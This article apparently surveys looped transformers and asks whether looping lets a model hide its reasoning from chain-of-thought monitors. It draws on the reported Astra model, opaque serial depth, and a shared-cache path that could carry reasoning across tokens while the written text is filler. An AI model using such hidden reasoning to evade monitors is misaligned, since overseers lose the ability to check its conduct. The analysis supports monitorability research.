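In an untrained network, layers with separate weights add updates to the hidden state that point in unrelated directions and partly cancel out, so the sum of N updates is only about √N times as long as one update. A shared block applies the same weights to a similar hidden state each time, so its updates point in similar directions and their sum grows in proportion to N. After 64 updates, the sum is about 8 times as long as one update with separate layers and about 64 times as long with a shared block. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-μP*, measured both patterns in untrained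 transformers. After training, the updates from different loops still pointed in similar directions, except those from the last loop. To correct for this growth, they multiply each update by 1/N. The same learning rate then worked best for one to eight loops.

The growth helps explain why training with many loops is unstable. It could also cause problems at test time, because extra loops may produce larger hidden states than the final layers were trained on. Wang and colleagues did not test this. Huginn rescales its hidden state after each loop, so it should not have this problem.

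Prairie and colleagues trace much of the instability to the matrix that carries the hidden state from one loop to the next. If the matrix multiplies one component of the hidden state by 1.1 in each loop, that component grows 21-fold in 32 loops and 446-fold in 64. In their failed training runs, the largest such factor reached 1 or more. Parcae keeps all these factors between 0 and 1, and it trained successfully at a learning rate five times the highest that worked for the plain looped model.

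Extra loops can also fail when the hidden state stays the same size. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns which points in a network are connected. Each loop triples the length of the paths the model can detect. After training with three loops on paths of 4 points, the model was exactly right on paths of 16 points with six loops, but wrong with fewer or more.

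With too few loops, the model misses connections between distant points. Too many loops also cause errors, because of what the model learned in training. Three loops left some error even on the training examples, and the model learned to reduce it by blending in a little of a uniform answer in which all points are equally connected. After t loops, the part of the hidden state that distinguishes connected points from unconnected ones has been multiplied by γ^((3^t − 1)/2), where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.995, this factor is 0.94 after three loops, 0.16 after six and 0.004 after seven, when almost only the uniform answer remains and the model predicts connections everywhere. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work, but it can also make learning much slower.

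Real language models are far more complicated, so their failures may have other causes. Even on simple tasks, results can depend on luck. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), some looped models learned to add binary numbers much longer than those in training, while others with the same design failed on numbers only slightly longer, even though the test used the best loop count for each input length.

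### Choosing the number of loops for each token

If extra loops can do harm, a model needs to know when to stop. Ouro has a learned exit gate for this. After each loop t, the gate uses the hidden state to compute λ_t, the probability of stopping now if the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is

p(t) = λ_t (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_(t−1))

and the fourth loop gets whatever is left. If the first three values of λ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the four probabilities are 0.20, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. The model stops when their running sum reaches a threshold chosen by the user. With a threshold of 0.8, it would stop after the third loop, where the sum is 0.84.

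Training minimises the following quantity for each token:

Σ p(t) ℓ(t) − β H(p)

Here ℓ(t) is the prediction error after loop t, and H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. Without the entropy term, the gate would soon choose the fourth loop every time. Later loops predict better, so the gate gives them higher probabilities. They then get more of the training signal and improve further. Adaptive Computation Time instead penalises each step.

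In a later stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only if the next loop would noticeably reduce the error. The model then scored about 66% on MMLU with an average of 2.5 loops, close to its score with four. Without this stage, it scored about 64%. A much simpler rule, stopping when the hidden state barely changes, came within one or two points of the trained gate.

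You, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, found that most tokens don't need a second pass. They converted a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to run all its layers twice. The second pass barely changed the prediction error for 52% of tokens and increased it for another 22%. Their design, TaH2, trains the model together with the gate that decides which tokens get another pass, and checks during training whether another pass would help each token.

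Over ten tests, the ordinary model averaged 37.7%. A version of TaH2 that ran two passes on every token averaged 39.4% with twice the arithmetic per token. When the gate chose one or two passes for each token, the average was 40.6% with 1.21 times the arithmetic, so skipping the second pass on some tokens seems to have improved the answers as well as saving computation. Allowing up to eight passes raised the average to 42.5% with 2.37 times the arithmetic.

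### Adding loops to a trained model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, but a developer can also convert an existing one. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, did this with three models of about a billion weights each. TinyLlama, for example, has 22 layers. They kept the first four as entry layers, looped eight later ones, used the last four as exit layers and discarded the other six. They then trained the converted model further, gradually increasing the average number of loops.

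Removing layers damaged the model, so they first trained it on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then on 26 billion that included maths. Training used an average of four loops. With 32 loops at test time, the converted model scored 51.2% on GSM8K, against 45.2% for the original TinyLlama after the same further training. On MMLU the two models were about level, at 44.8% and 44.4%. With one loop, the converted model scored only 26.5% on GSM8K, so here too most of the improvement from adding loops makes up for what the model loses by stopping early. The 32 loops also need much more compute, since they give an effective depth of 264 layers, twelve times that of the original, for a gain of 6 points on GSM8K.

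McLeish and colleagues also compared the models at equal training compute, using only maths data. The converted models did about as well as the originals at low compute and kept improving after the originals had levelled off.

### Loops or a longer chain of thought?

Most current reasoning models spend extra test-time compute by writing a longer chain of thought. Each token takes up space in the context, the limited text that the model can attend to, but extra loops don't. Geiping and colleagues add that looped models can learn from ordinary text, while chain-of-thought models need long worked examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, reduces this advantage because it can also teach models to write longer chains. It did not improve the looped model Ouro. Zhu and colleagues blame this partly on standard software for generating text quickly, which is designed to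 run every token through the same number of layers.

Loops save memory only if they share a key-value cache. With separate entries for all 32 loops, Huginn would need about 2.8 MB per token at 16 bits. Geiping and colleagues cut this to about 0.4 MB by overwriting old entries and keeping only four loops' worth. Huginn's score on a conversation test did not fall, even though it had not been trained to share a cache. Ouro needs all four loops' caches while it processes the prompt, and sharing them at that stage lowered its GSM8K score by over 10 points. While generating its answer, it can use only the last loop's cache, which takes a quarter of the memory. Its GSM8K score then stayed at 78.9%, and its score on a harder maths test fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. Keeping only the first loop's cache instead reduced the GSM8K score to 18.7%.

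Looping and chain of thought are both hard to speed up with parallel hardware, because each loop needs the result of the previous one and each written token needs the tokens before it. But loops may need fewer sequential steps. A logarithmic number of loops is enough for graph connectivity, and Zhu et al. note that known chain-of-thought methods take many more steps, although their comparison does not count total arithmetic. A variable number of loops is awkward for servers that process many requests together. You et al. modified their server to handle this, but TaH2 still took 30 to 34% longer to answer than the ordinary model, while doing 22% more arithmetic per token.

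Chains of thought have scaled much further than loops. A model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token takes another full pass through its layers. The benefits of looping have so far levelled off at 4 loops in Ouro and at around 32 in Huginn.

A model can both loop and write a chain of thought, as the Thinking versions of Ouro do, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to decide how to divide it. You et al. compared looped and ordinary models that all wrote chains of thought, at equal total computation per answer. The ordinary model used less computation per token, so it could write more. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, models with loops in the style of Ouro and Huginn gained more from each doubling of computation (2.1 to 2.3 points, against 1.8), but they were less accurate than the ordinary model across the whole range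 of computation where the two could be compared. For these designs, it was better to use the computation on a longer chain of thought than on loops.

TaH2 did better, reaching 15.4% with the same computation as the ordinary model, which levelled off at 12.0%. TaH2 also scored higher with larger models, averaging 58.5% against 56.1% at 8 billion weights, but that comparison did not match total computation. All the looped models in this experiment started as ordinary ones and learned to loop from only a few billion tokens, so designs like Ouro's might do better if they were trained with loops from the start. The experiment also doesn't show whether loops could replace written reasoning, because every model wrote its reasoning out.

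## Does looping hide a model's reasoning?

Looping lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything. How much more depends on the number of loops and on how the model stores earlier results, and OpenAI has published neither for Astra. Tests show that Astra's reasoning is clearly harder for overseers to follow than that of earlier models, but the published results do not separate the effect of looping from that of the other changes.

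### Why ordinary models have to write things down

Developers look for misbehaviour partly by monitoring a model's chain of thought, usually with a second model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect this to work on hard tasks. In an ordinary transformer, information only moves up through the layers. Once layer 10 has processed a token, later tokens can use the result in layer 11 and above, but never in layer 5. The only way back to layer 1 is to write a token, which the model then reads as new input. So a chain of dependent steps too long for the stack of layers has to pass through written text.

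The argument applies only to long reasoning. A model can do short reasoning entirely inside its layers, and the text it writes may still be incomplete or misleading.

Opaque serial depth measures how long the hidden part of a model's reasoning can get. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define it as the longest chain of dependent computations between two points that people can read, such as two written tokens. They break the model into simple operations on at most two numbers. Adding 1,000 numbers counts as 10 steps rather than 999, because many of the additions can happen at once. The true depth is that of the shallowest equivalent circuit of reasonable size, which is generally too hard to find, so they calculate upper bounds. These range from 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 11,662 for the largest.

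Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out stricter rules for what counts as readable and give an approximate formula for ordinary transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the size of the hidden state, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. Their operations can do more in one step, so the results are not comparable with the Gemma figures above. With d = 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 82 steps, so a 32-layer model has a depth of 2,624. Running all 32 layers twice doubles this to 5,248. Doubling the text's length adds only one step per layer.

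According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. By the same formula, Huginn would have a depth of about 11,000 with 32 loops and 21,000 with 64, assuming a 4,096-token text and no shared cache. A small model can therefore become deeper than the deepest open models just by looping more. These numbers measure how much hidden reasoning a model has room for, which may be far more than it actually does.

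### The report about Astra

The dispute became public on 1 September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) recounts that an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" told the outlet that OpenAI was using recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in its hidden states instead of in words.

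The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, replied to the company that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and called for an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Kahn (2026) collected several of these reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*.

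A looped model can write a chain of thought between its passes through the layers, as the Thinking versions of Ouro do. Kahn's article also describes looped models as producing no readable text except the final answer, which is wrong. It is unclear how much of the reasoning still has to appear in the chain of thought.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph for its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that this might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He did not deny that Astra uses looping. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

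Pachocki's figure is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth and it is unclear whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so it may be the wrong baseline. If GPT-4 had 100 layers and Astra's immediate predecessor had 70, an Astra with an effective depth of 190 would fit his statement and still be 2.7 times as deep as that predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think an increase of two or three times is possible.

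Pachocki promised to share more details about the architecture later, but when Hashim asked for them, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. The system card OpenAI published on 3 September discusses "architectural changes" only in general terms. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still described looping in Astra as suggested by reporting. Pachocki's comparison covered the frontier models of early September, so we can't assume it holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

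### Is a loop worse than more layers?

A 32-layer model that loops twice is no deeper than an ordinary 64-layer model. If a model's capacity for hidden reasoning depends only on its depth, anyone who accepts the 64-layer model has no reason to object to the looped one. The looped model might even hide less reasoning, since repeating a layer generally adds less capability than adding a new one.

But models of equal depth can still differ in how well they reason silently. In a nested arithmetic test by Zhu and colleagues, models had to answer without writing any steps, and those with looped layers did far better than those with separate layers and the same effective depth. This is one of the few comparisons that isolate the effect of looping, but the models were tiny and the task suits repetition, so the result may not hold for a model like Astra.

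A stronger objection is that a developer can raise a looped model's loop count after training by changing a setting, whereas making an ordinary model deeper requires a new training run. OpenAI might have trained Astra with many loops and restricted it to a few for now, in which case competition could push the number up quickly.

Results with open models suggest that hiding reasoning in extra loops would be difficult. Each loop takes more computation, and loops beyond the number used in training rarely help. Whether they do harm seems to depend on how the model was trained. Ouro got worse with extra loops, while Huginn, which trained with varying loop counts, levelled off. The largest open looped models run only two loops, which suggests that higher counts aren't currently worth the computation. That could change, and if a company didn't publish its loop counts, outsiders would have difficulty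 noticing.

### When depth builds up from token to token

All these figures assume that depth resets with each written token. Some memory-saving methods break this assumption. When loops share a key-value cache, a late loop of one token can pass results directly to an early loop of the next.

Suppose a model runs 10 loops per token but has cache slots for only 5, as in the scheme that Geiping and colleagues used to shrink Huginn's cache. Loops 1 and 6 use the first slot, loops 2 and 7 the second, and so on. One path through the first slot goes as follows:

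1. Token A goes through all its loops. Loop 6 overwrites the keys and values that loop 1 stored.
2. Loop 1 of token B reads the first slot and gets results that have already been through five loops.
3. Token B works on them for another five loops, and its own loop 6 stores the outcome in the same slot.
4. Loop 1 of token C starts from results that have been through ten loops.

Each further token adds five loops to the longest path, although no single token ever goes through more than ten.

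| Tokens generated | Longest path with separate slots | Longest path with 5 shared slots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 loops | 10 loops |
| 2 | 10 loops | 15 loops |
| 10 | 10 loops | 55 loops |
| 1,000 | 10 loops | 5,005 loops |

The model still has to write tokens to keep the process going, but its reasoning no longer has to pass through them, so in principle the text could be filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth in this design grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a low loop count would not limit it.

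Not all cache sharing has this effect. In the design by Monea and colleagues, only the first loop writes the full cache, so early loops can't read later loops' results. Ouro can generate text using only the last loop's cache, in which case the first loop of each token reads results from the fourth loop of the previous token. This creates a path from late loops back to early ones, and the path grows by three loops per token. Sharing lowered Ouro's scores slightly or not at all, so a developer might well adopt it just to save memory.

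It's less clear that a model would learn to use the path. Training normally processes all tokens in parallel, one loop at a time, so the later loops of earlier tokens haven't been computed when the first loop runs. The same is true when a model reads a prompt. The path is available mainly while the model is generating text, so standard training would not directly teach the model to use it. No public evidence shows that Astra shares its cache this way, but Pachocki's statement does not rule it out.

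### What the measurements can show

The main evidence that Astra is harder to monitor comes from tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In these tests, Astra performs a task and a monitor, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced its answer. The monitor scores higher for catching real cases and for avoiding false alarms.

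Averaged over all tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed for longer chains. A monitor that saw only actions and final outputs did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes nearly empty. But in two of the test environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its chains were as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

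Shorter chains could mean that looping moved reasoning into the hidden states, or that the model is better and needs fewer written steps. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in their training as well as in whatever changed in the architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of looping. A cleaner test would vary only the loop count of a single model and check whether it writes less when it loops more.

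Astra can also do much more without any chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the length of tasks it can complete this way, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold. Earlier work on open models suggested that this length doubles when the number of layers grows by 30%, although the researchers had little confidence in the exact figure. If that figure is right, a tenfold increase would need about 2.4 times as many layers, which is within the range that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible for Astra. But deeper models also tend to be larger and better trained, so depth may explain only part of the increase, and the match could be a coincidence.

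OpenAI's researchers have mostly pointed to other causes. Tomek Korbak, who was lead author of the 2025 paper and later worked at OpenAI, blamed the decline on models becoming more intelligent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI writes in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. That leaves open whether architecture contributed to the shorter chains or to the tenfold increase.

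OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published two months later on 10 November, gives architecture a larger role. In the summary, the researchers conclude that "some architectural changes" and lower perplexity in the base model, meaning the model before it learns to reason at length, improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain of thought. The summary does not single out looping, so it supports the general claim that architecture matters but does not show how much looping contributes.

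Differences in perplexity make the question harder to settle. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. More data, more weights and better designs all lower perplexity. If looping helped Astra predict text better, it could have increased hidden reasoning by lowering perplexity, as those other improvements can, in addition to any effect of depth. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity.

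The decline may also extend beyond one model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the frontier systems the AI Security Institute tests before release, and that some of these properties are weakening faster than expected.

LatentMathBench, an informal public benchmark, tests serial reasoning more directly. The prompt lists many small calculations, such as "b = b − d" followed by "d = a + 1", and the model must reply with a single number and no written reasoning. Astra could handle about 4 times as many steps as the next best OpenAI model before its success rate fell to 50%, and about 7 times as many as GPT-4. On some long but simple lists, however, Astra could guess the result without doing every step. On stricter variants, which used only swaps or operations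 that make guessing harder, all the models did worse, but Astra still led by a factor of about 3.

Astra could have a threefold lead over GPT-4 on swaps without being much more than twice as deep. A model can combine many steps in parallel, so the number of steps it can handle need not be proportional to its depth. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, tracking twice as many rearrangements took only about 4.8 more layers. At that rate, a threefold lead would need about 8 extra layers and no loop. Their models were trained specifically for the task, so the number won't carry over exactly, but a modest difference in depth could still produce a large lead. Better training could also explain some of it.

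The benchmark also isn't good evidence for a shared cache. All the calculations are in the prompt, which models normally read in parallel, and the answer is only a few tokens long. Little would therefore build up through the path from late loops to early ones.

### Reading the states between loops

Looping may also give overseers new intermediate states to read. Because Huginn learned to predict text after many different numbers of loops, its exit layers can convert the hidden state after any loop into a word. Researchers found that these intermediate states decode into meaningful words. In an informal experiment with the 2.6B Ouro model, the predicted token was the same after every loop for more than 95% of tokens. A monitor could concentrate on the remaining tokens, where later loops changed the prediction.

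Those few can matter a lot, since the Thinking version of the same model gets most of its score on competition problems from the loops after the first. Many of the changes only affect phrasing, and even when a change is important, the decoded words show what changed but not why.

The decoded words also leave out most of what the model is computing. Huginn's hidden state has 5,280 numbers per token, or about 84,000 bits at 16 bits each, while a choice among 128,000 possible tokens conveys at most 17 bits. A written chain of thought has the same limit per token, but the model has to work from what it wrote whenever the reasoning is too long for its layers. A looped model doesn't depend on the decoded words, because the next loop receives the full hidden state whether or not anyone decodes it. The words could look harmless while the reasoning that matters continues in the rest of the vector.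 For this reason, being able to decode the states between loops does not reduce a model's opaque serial depth under the rules of Sheffield and colleagues.
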